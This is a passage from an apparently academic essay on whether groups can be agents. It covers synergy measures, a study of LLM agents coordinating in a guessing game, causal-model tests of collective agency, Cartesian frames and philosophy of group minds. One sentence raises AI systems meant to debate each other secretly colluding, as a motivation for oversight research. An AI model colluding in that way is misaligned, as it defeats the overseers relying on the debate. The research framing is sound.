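A lamp shows how the measures can differ. Suppose someone tosses a coin every minute and flips the lamp's switch if the coin lands heads. Knowing whether the lamp is on now doesn't help us predict whether it will be on a minute later, so the organismal score is 0. But if we also know the toss, we can predict the lamp perfectly, so the other two scores are 1 bit each. If nobody touches the lamp, the three scores are 1, 1 and 0 bits, assuming the lamp was equally likely to be on or off to begin with.

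An untouched lamp thus gets the highest organismal score possible for something with two states, though it is not an agent. The raw score also tends to be higher for large collections. If nothing connects the dentist, the goalkeeper and the piano tuner, the trio's organismal score is the sum of their individual scores. A more useful measure would count only the information that the parts don't carry separately.

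### Information that no part carries alone

That is what synergy is meant to capture. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the information that two sources carry about a target into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = redundant + unique to *X*₁ + unique to *X*₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together.

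The purest example is the "exclusive or" rule, which many staircase lights follow. There is a switch at each end of the stairs, and the light is on if exactly one of them is up:

| Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Down | Off |
| Down | Up | On |
| Up | Down | On |
| Up | Up | Off |

If all four combinations of switch positions are equally likely, the light is still as likely to be on as off when we know the position of only one switch. Knowing both positions gives us one bit of information, which is enough to determine whether the light is on. None of that bit is redundant or unique to one switch, so all of it is synergistic.

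Most cases are less clear, because the formula has four unknown parts and we can measure only three quantities: the information from each source alone and from both together. Researchers have to add a definition of redundancy or synergy, and their definitions give different results. Suppose a vault opens only if two people both turn their keys, and each independently does so half the time. Knowing what both people did provides 0.81 bits of information about whether the vault opens, and knowing what only one did provides 0.31. A common rule sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the individual amounts, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas also work through a definition that counts as synergy only the information one could reveal about the target without revealing anything about either source by itself. By that definition, the vault has 0.31 bits of synergy.

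The result also depends on the target. Suppose the dentist is drilling half the time and the goalkeeper independently dives left half the time. If the target is whether exactly one of these is happening, the two strangers have a full bit of synergy. Riedl and Rosas avoid this by calling a system emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task, but they acknowledge that the theory does not determine what to treat as the parts, the target or the timescale.

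### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) tested for synergy in groups of ten agents, each run by a large language model. In every round, each agent chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

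Suppose ten agents each guess a number, and their guesses must add up to 103. If everyone guesses 10, the total is too low, but if everyone then moves to 11, it is too high. Agents that all follow the same strategy can go back and forth like this forever. They could succeed if three guessed 11 and seven guessed 10, but nobody can assign those roles.

Riedl gave the groups three kinds of instruction:

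- Plain: the rules of the game, with advice to start by guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- Persona: the same, but each agent also received an invented character, such as a Serbian quantum engineer in Berlin who likes classical music.
- Theory of mind: the persona instructions, plus a request to think about what others might guess and adjust to complement them.

The main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 200 groups for each kind of instruction. Riedl converted each guess into its deviation from an equal share of the target and, for most tests, classified the deviations as high or low.

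One test compared how well the group's present error predicts its next error with the sum of how well each agent's guess does so. If *V* is the group's error, *V*′ its next error and *X*ₖ the guess of agent *k*, the score is

*I*(*V*; *V*′) − Σ *I*(*X*ₖ; *V*′)

A positive score suggests synergy, but a negative score is inconclusive because the sum counts redundant information more than once. Riedl also tested for synergy in how pairs of agents predict their own joint next move. A third test measured how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and how much they improve on the best pair among them. Riedl also fitted statistical models to test whether individual agents behaved in persistently different ways.

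Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the data. One shuffle swaps guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the total but destroys any lasting roles. Another rearranges short blocks of rounds, which disrupts longer-term coordination. Riedl also simulated a baseline of simple agents that all searched for the midpoint without trying to coordinate.

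The results for GPT-4.1 were mixed:

| | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group error carries more than the sum of its parts | Yes | Yes | Yes, more weakly |
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents jointly predict the next error | No | No | Yes |
| Three agents predict more than the best pair | Slightly | No | No |
| Agents with persistently different behaviour | Least | More | Most |

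The result in the first row depends on pooling the groups. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed that test at the 5 per cent level, no more than we might expect by chance. The evidence for synergy between pairs in the theory-of-mind groups is also fragile. It fell just short of significance after correction against the shuffled data. When Riedl classified guesses into three levels instead of two, these groups clearly failed one version of the test but were the only ones to pass another that used the simulated searchers as a baseline. Riedl gives more weight to that stricter baseline and attributes the failure to sparse data.

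The theory-of-mind instruction had its clearest effect on the third test, where three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only under this instruction. Their guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair, so Riedl concludes that the groups became stable through pairwise alignment and not through more complex patterns. Groups given this instruction did not solve the task significantly more often than the other groups.

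Across all the groups, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their combination did. This fits the task, since the agents must agree on which direction to move the total while making different contributions to it. The particular characters Riedl assigned didn't seem to matter.

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, running 100 groups per instruction for each model. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, succeeded in at most 14 per cent of games, and most of its groups got stuck going back and forth. Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded in between 51 and 75 per cent and generally gave stronger evidence of synergy, though not on every test. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the other agents were doing, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

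### One agent or an integrated system?

Riedl and Rosas treat the experiment as a confirmed case of emergence. They also think it goes beyond detection, because Riedl assigned the instructions at random and could therefore attribute differences between the groups to the instructions. They describe the theory-of-mind instruction as a control that shifts groups towards synergy. But the table fits that description poorly, since the groups given that instruction had the least evidence of synergy between pairs. Compared with the other groups, their members had more stable roles and were better aligned with the group's overall error.

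Even if the synergy were beyond doubt, it alone would not make a group an agent. A staircase light controlled by two switches has as much synergy as two switches can have, but it has no goals. Riedl also cautions that synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition and can arise in processes as simple as the spread of a contagion.

An agent also doesn't seem to need much synergy. A company's clerks might all apply the same written policy, which they revise together whenever customers complain. Each clerk's behaviour would reveal the policy, so most of the information the clerks carry about what the company will do would be redundant. Yet the company could still have goals and act on them, and the redundancy would help it keep working if a clerk fell ill. Riedl and Rosas point out that synergy, however, is often fragile, because losing one source can destroy information that depends on all of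 them.

The guessing groups are better candidates for agency than a staircase light, because they have a target and adjust their behaviour when they miss it. But the simulated searchers do that too, without coordinating. A more revealing test would be to force one agent to guess five too high in every round and see whether the other nine lowered their guesses to compensate.

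## Testing a one-agent model by intervening on the group

Forcing one of ten agents to guess too high is an intervention, a change that someone makes to a system from outside. Interventions can distinguish between models that fit ordinary observations equally well. Suppose a bakery's customers order 100 loaves a day, and its day and night shifts bake 50 each. The shifts might be matching demand, or they might be following a number that a former owner wrote on the wall. If orders rise to 140, the shifts will bake more only if they are matching demand.

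Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond build a test of group agency on this idea in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They replace the group with a single rational agent in a simplified model, then check whether the model still predicts correctly when something changes. The test doesn't require shared intentions or joint commitments, and they don't claim it captures everything philosophers mean by agency.

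### Games as causal models

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule that determines its value, or the probabilities of its values, from its direct causes. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, whose sprinkler makes his grass greener. If someone turns off the sprinkler, the grass becomes less green, but painting the grass green doesn't affect the sprinkler.

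A causal game adds agents to a causal model. Some of its variables are decisions, which have no rule until an agent chooses one, and others are payoffs. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a worker who wants a job and can go to university first. The worker is either hard-working or lazy, but the firm's hiring system can observe only whether the worker has a degree. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, while getting a degree subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by rejecting a hard one.

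The firm's best hiring rule depends on the share *p* of applicants who are hard-working. If degrees reveal nothing about which applicants these are, hiring is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) on average and rejecting is worth −*p*, so the firm should hire everyone if *p* is above 1/3 and nobody if it is below. To represent this dependence, Hammond and colleagues pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which records the rule that the variable follows. The mechanism variable for hiring is the firm's policy, and the one for temperament is *p*. An arrow from *p* to the policy means that the firm would change its policy if *p* changed.

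Agents can adapt to a change in a mechanism but not to a one-off change in a variable. For example, if a clerical error gives one lazy worker a degree, the firm applies its existing policy and may make a bad hire. But if the university announces that it will give everyone a degree, the firm can stop relying on degrees.

The worker's best policy also depends on the firm's, so arrows between mechanism variables can form a cycle. A solution is a set of mutually consistent policies, and a game may have several. If every agent plays a best response to the others, the solutions are Nash equilibria, in which no agent can do better by changing its own policy alone.

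### Agents that would change their policies

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already used mechanism variables to detect individual agents. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" describes a procedure for finding agents by experiment. In its example, a mouse on an icy floor can go left or right, and the cheese is usually on the right. The mouse changes its policy if experimenters start putting the cheese on the left and give it time to learn this. It also adapts if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually slides to the side opposite the one it chose. But if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops adapting to the ice. The experimenters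 can conclude that the mouse cares about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat and its designers together pass, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known that the heater worked this way.

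Jørgensen and colleagues define agency relative to a utility function *U* and a notion of rationality *R*. Let *c* be a setting of all the mechanism variables except the policy we are examining. It therefore includes other agents' policies as well as facts about the environment. For each *c*, *R* gives a list of acceptable policies. If *R* is best response, the list is

*R*(*c*) = the policies *s* with the highest expected value of *U*, given *s* and *c*

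A decision-maker is an agent relative to *R* and *U* if its policy is on the list for every possible *c*. Having the best policy for present circumstances is not enough.

Anything is an agent relative to a constant utility function, so the definition of a non-trivial agent requires that it would respond differently to the same observations in at least two settings of the other mechanisms. A hiring system that accepts only graduates treats applicants differently, but it is at most a trivial agent if it would keep that policy even after the university began giving degrees to everyone.

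### When a simpler model is faithful

To apply this definition to a group, we need a detailed model of its members and a simple model in which one decision-maker stands for the group. An alignment matches each variable in the simple model with one or more variables in the detailed model. A value mapping, τ, translates outcomes, for example by adding up the loaves the two shifts bake. An intervention mapping, ω, translates changes in mechanisms, for example by turning changes in individual customers' orders into a change in total demand.

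The simple model is a mechanised abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention *y* that ω can translate,

τ(result of *y* in the detailed model) = result of ω(*y*) in the simple model

Intervening on the group and then simplifying it to one agent must give the same result as simplifying first and then intervening on the one-agent model. The two models must also agree when nobody intervenes. If chance is involved, they must give the same probabilities, and if there are several equilibria, the same set of possibilities.

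Suppose we model the bakery as one agent that aims to bake as many loaves as customers order. When orders rise to 140, the day shift might bake 80 loaves and the night shift 60, which matches the model's prediction. If the shifts instead follow the number on the wall, they still bake 100 loaves, and the model fails.

The condition is hard to meet because ω may translate many different interventions on the group into the same intervention on the one-agent model. A café might order 40 more loaves, or 40 households might order one more each. If ω translates both into a rise of 40 in demand, both must have the same effect on output. The model fails if the bakery gives cafés priority and ignores some of the households' orders.

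An abstraction is strong if every intervention on the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to at least one intervention on the detailed model. In a related result, Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2026) prove in *Abstractions in Causal Models and Game Structures* that deriving a strategic model from a causal model and then abstracting it gives the same result as abstracting the causal model first and then deriving the strategic model.

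### An actor and its critic

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning show how a group can have a goal that none of its members has. An actor chooses an action, and its utility is the reward that a critic predicts the action will bring. The critic's utility is −(*R* − *Y*)², where *R* is the actual reward and *Y* the prediction, so it does best by predicting accurately.

Imagine a driverless taxi that can take a bridge or a tunnel, where the reward is a tip. It has a 25 per cent chance of arriving early by the bridge and a 75 per cent chance by the tunnel. Passengers tip 80 per cent of the time if they arrive early and 20 per cent if they arrive late. An accurate critic then predicts a 35 per cent chance of a tip by the bridge:

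0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

We can intervene on the roads or on the passengers:

| | Chance of a tip by bridge | Chance of a tip by tunnel | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 35% | 65% | Tunnel |
| Repairs raise the bridge's chance of an early arrival to 90% | 74% | 65% | Bridge |
| Passengers tip 20% of the time if early and 80% if late | 65% | 35% | Bridge |

In every row, the taxi does what a single agent maximising tips would do, although neither component is maximising them. An inflated prediction would serve the actor's objective as well as a real tip, and the critic could score perfectly on a route where nobody ever tipped. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the taxi's behaviour matches the single agent's for any probabilities, and that the one-agent model is a strong abstraction of the pair.

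This solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues discussed. If a diagram of the system shows only the critic as an agent, a standard method for analysing incentives implies that the system has no incentive to influence the state of the world or the reward, yet it seems to be trying to influence both. Their procedure finds two agents, so the standard method, which handles only one, doesn't apply. They also drew a simpler diagram in which one agent pursues the reward, but they didn't show why the simplification was legitimate.

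The result depends on the critic being right about both routes, but the critic is scored only on the route the actor takes. Suppose the critic still puts the chance of a tip on the repaired bridge at 35 per cent. The taxi then keeps using the tunnel, although an agent that wanted tips and knew about the repairs would use the bridge. The critic predicts the tunnel's tips correctly, and neither component can improve its score while the other's policy stays the same.

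The one-agent model also has no variable for the critic. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls variables omitted in this way "forgotten". If a vandal made the critic rate the bridge at 100 per cent, the taxi would take the bridge however rarely passengers tipped there. The proof doesn't cover this intervention, because ω has no translation for it.

### Members with fixed policies

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't be non-trivial agents. Suppose a simple model is a strong abstraction of a group, and two further conditions hold:

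1. Every member whose decision goes into the group's decision has a fixed policy, which doesn't depend on any other mechanism.
2. The simple model doesn't treat different observations by the group as the same.

The group's decision-maker in the simple model is then not a non-trivial agent. Because the abstraction is strong, any setting of the other mechanisms in the simple model can be produced by some intervention on the detailed model. For any two such settings, the members have the same policies, so they respond to the same observations in the same way. By the second condition, the simple model preserves the distinctions between observations, so it must also show the group responding in the same way. The group therefore never changes its policy.

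The second condition is necessary because merging observations can make a fixed policy look flexible. For example, suppose a doorkeeper admits all adults and no children. If a model records only that a visitor has arrived, the doorkeeper will seem to become stricter whenever more of the visitors are children.

The proposition would apply to a team of programs whose policies never change, even if the programs react to messages and pass work to each other. It is less clear whether it applies to programs that keep notes and change their behaviour as the notes accumulate. If the notes are observations, each program may have a fixed policy for using them, but if they are part of the policy, the policy changes and the proposition doesn't apply. Jørgensen and colleagues hope results like this could help show that AI systems meant to argue against each other aren't secretly working together, but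 this proposition can't do so if the systems learn from each other.

### Two agents with the same goal

Kenton and colleagues' procedure merges agents that share a utility function. In their example, a robot helps a person whose preferences it can't observe directly. The two have the same utility function, and the procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error despite the shared utility function. It arises because the case violates an assumption of their method.

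In the framework of Jørgensen and colleagues, a group doesn't count as one agent just because its members share a goal. Their example has the same payoffs as Hi-Lo, where two players who best-respond to each other may both choose High or both choose Low. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose High for both. The one-agent model therefore excludes the case where both choose Low, which might happen with two players, so it isn't a valid abstraction.

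Suppose instead that each player asks which of its options would lead to the best outcome if the other adapted to it. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first mover rationality. Both players now choose High, and the one-agent model becomes a strong abstraction. First mover rationality resembles team reasoning, except that each player still thinks in terms of its own choice and the other's response. It works only if one outcome is best. If both choosing Low paid as much as both choosing High, one player could choose High and the other Low, and both would get nothing.

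### Pollution in five countries

Jørgensen and colleagues also apply the framework to larger groups, in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The smallest country has 99 citizens and the largest 412. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country's pollution is *q* and the world's total is *Q*, a citizen's utility is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²

where *a*, *b* and *d* vary between citizens. The first two terms reflect the citizen's attitude to pollution by their own country, and the third is the harm from pollution worldwide. The interventions lower *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as taxes or advocacy might.

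The detailed model finds an equilibrium among all 1,000 citizens. The simple model has only five agents, the countries, whose utility functions have the same form with coefficients *A*, *B* and *D*. In equilibrium, each country's pollution is

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*) × *Q*

If other countries cut their pollution, *Q* falls and this country pollutes more. The simulation compares three ways of voting:

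- Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG): citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments makes honesty their best policy. The country chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens.
- Median: the country adopts the median of its citizens' votes.
- Random dictator: a randomly chosen citizen decides.

The equilibrium depends only on the ratios *A*/*B* and *D*/*B*, and one observation of a country's pollution isn't enough to determine both. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore assume that the interventions change only *A*/*B*. For the first two voting rules, they estimate *D*/*B* from how a country responds when they intervene only on the other countries. For random dictators, they use the average ratio among the country's citizens. They then train a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict *A*/*B* for each country from the changes to all the citizens' preferences.

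They tested the predictions on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicts the pollution that would occur without any intervention, or its average in the case of random dictators. The table gives the average error in *q*, summed over the five countries:

| Voting rule | Baseline | One-agent-per-country model | Model's error compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
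| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

For scale, total pollution without interventions would be about 8.3 under VCG if all the citizens had average preferences.

Under VCG, we know in advance that an exact abstraction exists, because each country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights, and this sum has the form that the simple model assumes. The remaining error therefore comes from imperfect learning. Median voting has no such formula, so its low error is more informative. A country that adopts the median vote acts as its median voter would want, which explains the low error when the voters who are the median at different times have similar preferences.

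The poor result for random dictators doesn't prove that no suitable mapping exists. Each country pollutes exactly as much as its randomly drawn dictator wants, so a mapping that used the results of the draw could give each country its dictator's utility function and predict pollution perfectly. But the network received only the changes in preferences, so it couldn't predict who would be drawn. The baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other rules, probably because the draw matters much more than the interventions do. A fairer test would compare the probabilities of different outcomes, as the definition of abstraction requires, instead of having the network predict each draw.

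### Too much freedom in the mapping

Success in learning a mapping isn't proof of agency either. We can rearrange the equilibrium formula to get

*A*/*B* = 2 × (*q* + (*D*/*B*) × *Q*)

So for any five levels of pollution and any positive values of *D*/*B*, some values of *A*/*B* make those levels an equilibrium. Even if each country set its pollution by the third decimal place of its average tax rate, a complicated enough mapping could represent the countries as five rational agents, because each country's utility function can depend on the interventions on all 1,000 citizens. The low error for median voting therefore shows that the network could learn the mapping, but not that only an agent would have behaved this way.

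The test would be harder to pass if each country's utility function could depend only on interventions on its own citizens. The model would then have to predict how a country reacts to changes elsewhere without adjusting that country's goals to fit. It would also help to compare the model with a network that predicts pollution directly, without assuming any agents, because beating a baseline that ignores the interventions only shows that the model has learned something about their effects.

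Research on neural networks has a similar problem. Causal abstraction is a popular way to test whether a network implements some algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, the task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as Ann in "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". Untrained language models with random weights couldn't do this task, but the researchers still found mappings that matched them perfectly to an algorithm for it.

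Allowing only linear mappings avoids this result, but networks seem to store some information in non-linear ways, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their theorem is about neural networks, but a similar problem could arise for groups. Jørgensen and colleagues put few restrictions on ω and expect any others to come from the context, so whoever applies the definition has to decide what else to require.

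The modeller also chooses the variables, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can affect which agents their procedure finds. A commentary on their work, *but where do the variables of my causal model come from*, raises the question of what it means to intervene on an abstract variable. To make a company care more about profit, for example, someone could replace its chief executive or change its bonuses. If these have different effects, a model with a single variable for the company's interest in profit can't predict both unless the modeller distinguishes between the two interventions.

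*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' procedure can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables and none in essentially the same model without them. It also recommends measuring goal-directedness by degrees instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition also relies on mechanism variables and gives a yes-or-no verdict, but the size of the errors in a test like the voting simulation could serve as a measure of degree. Their framework also describes only equilibria, so it reveals little about a group whose members are still learning and whose policies might cycle without settling.

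Intervening on the group doesn't rule out counting the dentist, the goalkeeper and the piano tuner as one agent. If we give the dentist different patients or the goalkeeper a different opponent, a single agent that maximises the sum of their utilities still makes the same choices as the three of them, so the one-agent model is a valid abstraction.

We could instead test whether members compensate for one another, for example by forcing one of the ten guessing agents to guess five too high. The definition of abstraction doesn't cover this experiment directly, because intervening on the group's decision in the simple model corresponds to fixing the policies of all its members at once, which leaves nobody free to respond. But we could count the agent we control as part of the environment and ask whether the other nine act as one agent trying to reach the target. To pass this test, they would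 have to lower their guesses by a total of five.

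## Whether the observer chooses the boundary

To test whether nine guessing agents compensate for a tenth, an experimenter first has to decide that the nine are the group and the tenth is part of its environment. Someone else could have drawn the line elsewhere. Burgess likewise lets an observer draw a boundary around any agents at all. A sceptic can turn this freedom into an argument that super-agents exist only in the eye of the beholder:

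1. Different observers can draw different boundaries around the same agents.
2. No fact favours one of these boundaries over the others.
3. If no fact favours one boundary, whether a collection is an agent depends on who is looking at it.

If the observer chooses the boundary, no collection is an agent in itself. A supplier might treat a company as one agent while a union organiser treats it as forty, and neither would be right or wrong.

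### One vault, four divisions

Premise 1 is true, and Cartesian frames give an exact way to show it. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents an agent by the options it can freely choose between. A Cartesian frame consists of a set of options for the agent, a set of states for the environment, and a rule that gives the possible world that results from each combination. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explains that the framework was motivated by the fact that traditional models assume one way of dividing up the world and don't allow switching to another.

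Suppose a vault has two locks, and Ana and Bo each hold a key. There are four possible worlds, depending on who turns a key. If Ana is the agent, the frame is:

| | Bo turns | Bo waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana turns | Both keys | Ana's key only |
| Ana waits | Bo's key only | Neither key |

If we swap the rows and columns, Bo becomes the agent and Ana becomes part of the environment. We can also move both choices to the same side of the boundary:

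| Agent | Agent's options | States of the environment | What the agent can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 2 | Whether her key turns |
| Bo | 2 | 2 | Whether his key turns |
| Ana and Bo | 4 | 1 | Which of the four worlds occurs |
| Nobody | 1 | 4 | Nothing |

Garrabrant and colleagues call it externalising when a choice moves from the agent to the environment, and internalising when it moves the other way. All four frames describe the same worlds, and nothing in those worlds makes one frame the correct one.

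*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* defines the tensor product, an operation that combines two agents into a team. The team's options are all pairs of its members' options. A state of the team's environment is a rule that matches each of Bo's choices with a column of Ana's table, and each of Ana's choices with a column of Bo's, so that both tables always give the same world. Only one such rule exists for the vault, so the tensor product is the pair's frame in the third row.

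The result changes if we describe the worlds less finely. Suppose they record only whether the vault opens. Ana and Bo then have identical tables:

| | The other turns | The other waits |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Open | Shut |
| Waits | Shut | Shut |

Now two rules satisfy the condition. Under one, the vault opens if both turn their keys, and under the other it stays shut whatever they do. The second appears because the coarser tables no longer show whether the vault might stay shut because Bo waited or because a guard jammed the door. So even the amount of control a team has can depend on the level of detail an observer chooses.

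The operation works only if the two agents do not overlap. If we combined Ana with the pair that already includes her, the new agent could turn Ana's key and leave it alone at the same time, which happens in no possible world.

Otherwise almost any two agents can be combined, the dentist and the piano tuner as easily as Ana and Bo. But a Cartesian frame contains no goals. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a table whose rows are a driver's options, a seaside road or a highway, and whose columns are rain, cloud and sun. If we swap the rows and columns, the weather becomes the "agent". Cartesian frames therefore support premise 1, but they don't show that everything inside a boundary is an agent in List's sense.

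### Agents at both levels

Kulveit makes a similar complaint, that Cartesian frames suit actions better than beliefs or goals. He wants a formalism in which a group and its members are the same type of object, an "agent", so a theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify. He also wants the formalism to describe conflict between levels, such as a company that aims to make its employees more loyal, or a group that increases its own agency by reducing that of its members. Kulveit sees some promise in active inference, a theory of action related to Friston's free energy principle, because it expresses everything as roughly one type, beliefs.

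A reviewer of Kulveit's dialogue sketches a simple model that applies one standard to individuals and groups. Two people each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin. An agent counts as intending its choice if some beliefs and some utility function over outcomes would make that choice better than every alternative.

Suppose Ana and Bo each toss a coin, as each may have intended. Ana might want the two results to match but believe that Bo will somehow pick the opposite of any side she picks. Tossing then gives her an even chance of a match, and picking a side gives her none. But the pair, as one agent, can't have intended the two tosses, because it could have picked any of the four outcomes, and the average utility of the four is never higher than the utility of the best one.

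Here a boundary around Ana encloses a possible intention and a boundary around both people doesn't, whatever an observer would prefer, which counts against premise 2. But in other cases the standard is much too easy to meet. If each person simply picks a side, the pair counts as intending the combination, and the dentist and the tuner could meet it in the same way.

### Patterns that exist before anyone finds them

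Daniel Dennett's intentional stance may look like a concession to the sceptic, because it relies on usefulness, which may vary between observers. According to *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), any object counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it is rational.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a "mild realism" that makes the observer less important. He considers pictures made of 900 black and white dots, each of which takes 900 bits to list dot by dot. If a picture shows black and white bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. On this view, the pattern is real whether or not anyone has thought of the shorter description. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice different patterns that were also there all along.

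Some boundaries are favoured over others because treating the group inside them as one agent shortens the description of what its members do. A year's record of everything a company's staff did about complaints may be far longer than the sentence "The company refunds anyone who complains within thirty days, except in these twelve cases". Drawing a boundary around an unrelated dentist, goalkeeper and piano tuner doesn't make the description of what they do any shorter.

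A utility function made up after the event doesn't shorten the description either, since it has to specify everything the strangers did. Dennett rejects a similar trick with the pictures. Someone could label one of them "F" and transmit a single letter, but a system with a name for every possible picture would need names as long as the pictures.

A short description is still not enough for agency, since "they all point into the wind" is a short description of a town's weathervanes. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that talk of beliefs and goals should group together behaviour that no mechanical explanation unites. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, but in each case it wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. One mechanism explains all the weathervanes, but when a bakery finds another miller, repairs its van and asks the night shift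 to stay late, these actions may have nothing in common except the aim of getting bread onto the shelves.

A sceptic might say that such patterns only make up for our ignorance. *Agency in Physics* (2020) holds that agency is a way of describing events that ignores some of the physical links between them, and that such a description is always incomplete or approximate. If so, a complete description of a company might contain no agents.

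Dennett's best example suggests otherwise. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and every other cell is off. Anyone can predict the grid perfectly from this rule. Yet a large enough arrangement of cells, perhaps ten trillion of them, could work as a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew this could predict what it would do next by looking for a good chess move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through many thousands of steps. An observer who only calculated the cells would know everything about the grid's physics but wouldn't see that it was playing chess.

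### Do groups have minds or only interpretations?

The philosopher Deborah Tollefsen applies this approach to groups in *Groups as Agents* (2015). On her interpretivist view, something has beliefs and intentions if and only if others can reliably make sense of its behaviour by treating it as rational. We do this successfully with many organisations, so she concludes that they have beliefs and intentions. She doesn't require anything further inside the organisation, because interpretivists don't require it of people either.

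Manuel Velasquez thinks people do have something further, because their beliefs and purposes literally reside in their conscious minds (Fourie, 2026, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*). In his view, a corporation has them only in an "as if" sense, either by analogy with people or because someone, such as a court, has declared that we should treat it as having them. The disagreement is mainly about what beliefs are. If they must be conscious, most companies probably have none, but List's definition of an agent doesn't require consciousness.

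List's realism about group agents rests on the claim that social science can't do without them. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, objects that this confuses levels of description with levels of existence. Thermodynamics describes a gas more simply than statistical mechanics does, but physicists can reduce the laws of thermodynamics to the behaviour of particles. Spiegel expects that AI may help researchers increasingly explain what groups do in terms of individuals, which would make group agents a convenience that social science could drop.

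Spiegel's point is a problem for anyone whose only reason for believing in group agents is that the alternative is too hard to calculate. But the comparison with gases helps the realist, since physicists can explain temperature by the motion of particles without concluding that gases have no temperature.

Kirk Ludwig's objection starts from language. "They lifted a piano" can mean two things:

- separately: for each person, there was a lifting of a piano that this person did
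- together: there was one lifting of a piano to which each of them, and nobody else, contributed.

The two readings differ only in whether "each person" or "one lifting" comes first in the logical structure. Neither refers to a further agent that did any lifting. "The team won" likewise means that there was one victory and all the players contributed to it. For institutions that outlive their members, Ludwig takes the name to refer to whoever fills the relevant roles at the time, some of whom may act for the rest.

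This analysis is a good reply to anyone who infers from grammar that group agents exist. It applies even to the company that buys a safety guard all its workers would reject, because the workers all contributed to the decision by following their rule. But it only shows that sentences about what a group does could be true without group agents. Whether a model with a group agent captures something real depends on the company's behaviour, and we can't settle that from Ludwig's two readings of a sentence.

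### Relative to a frame

So far the sceptic's target has been groups. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the argument to every agent. They start from an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that we can't judge any of these without an independent choice:

- Boundary: a person feeling the way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
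- Source of action: the verdict depends on which causal variables we put in the model.
- Goal: even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, so we need a principle for dismissing such goals.
- Adaptation: a fixed rule for responding to inputs looks adaptive if any change in output counts, and not if only a change of rule counts.

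Abel and colleagues call this set of choices a reference frame. They give a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame.

If they are right, companies are in no worse a position than people, which makes the sceptic's conclusion less striking. It also doesn't follow that agency is subjective, because something can depend on a frame of reference without depending on our opinions. A passenger asleep on a train, for example, is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, but once we have chosen a frame, our opinions make no difference to the passenger's speed. Premise 3 doesn't allow for this possibility.

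Abel and colleagues also describe the choices as arbitrary, but their examples don't show this. We have to choose some boundary, but some choices may be much better than others, and Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to select a frame.

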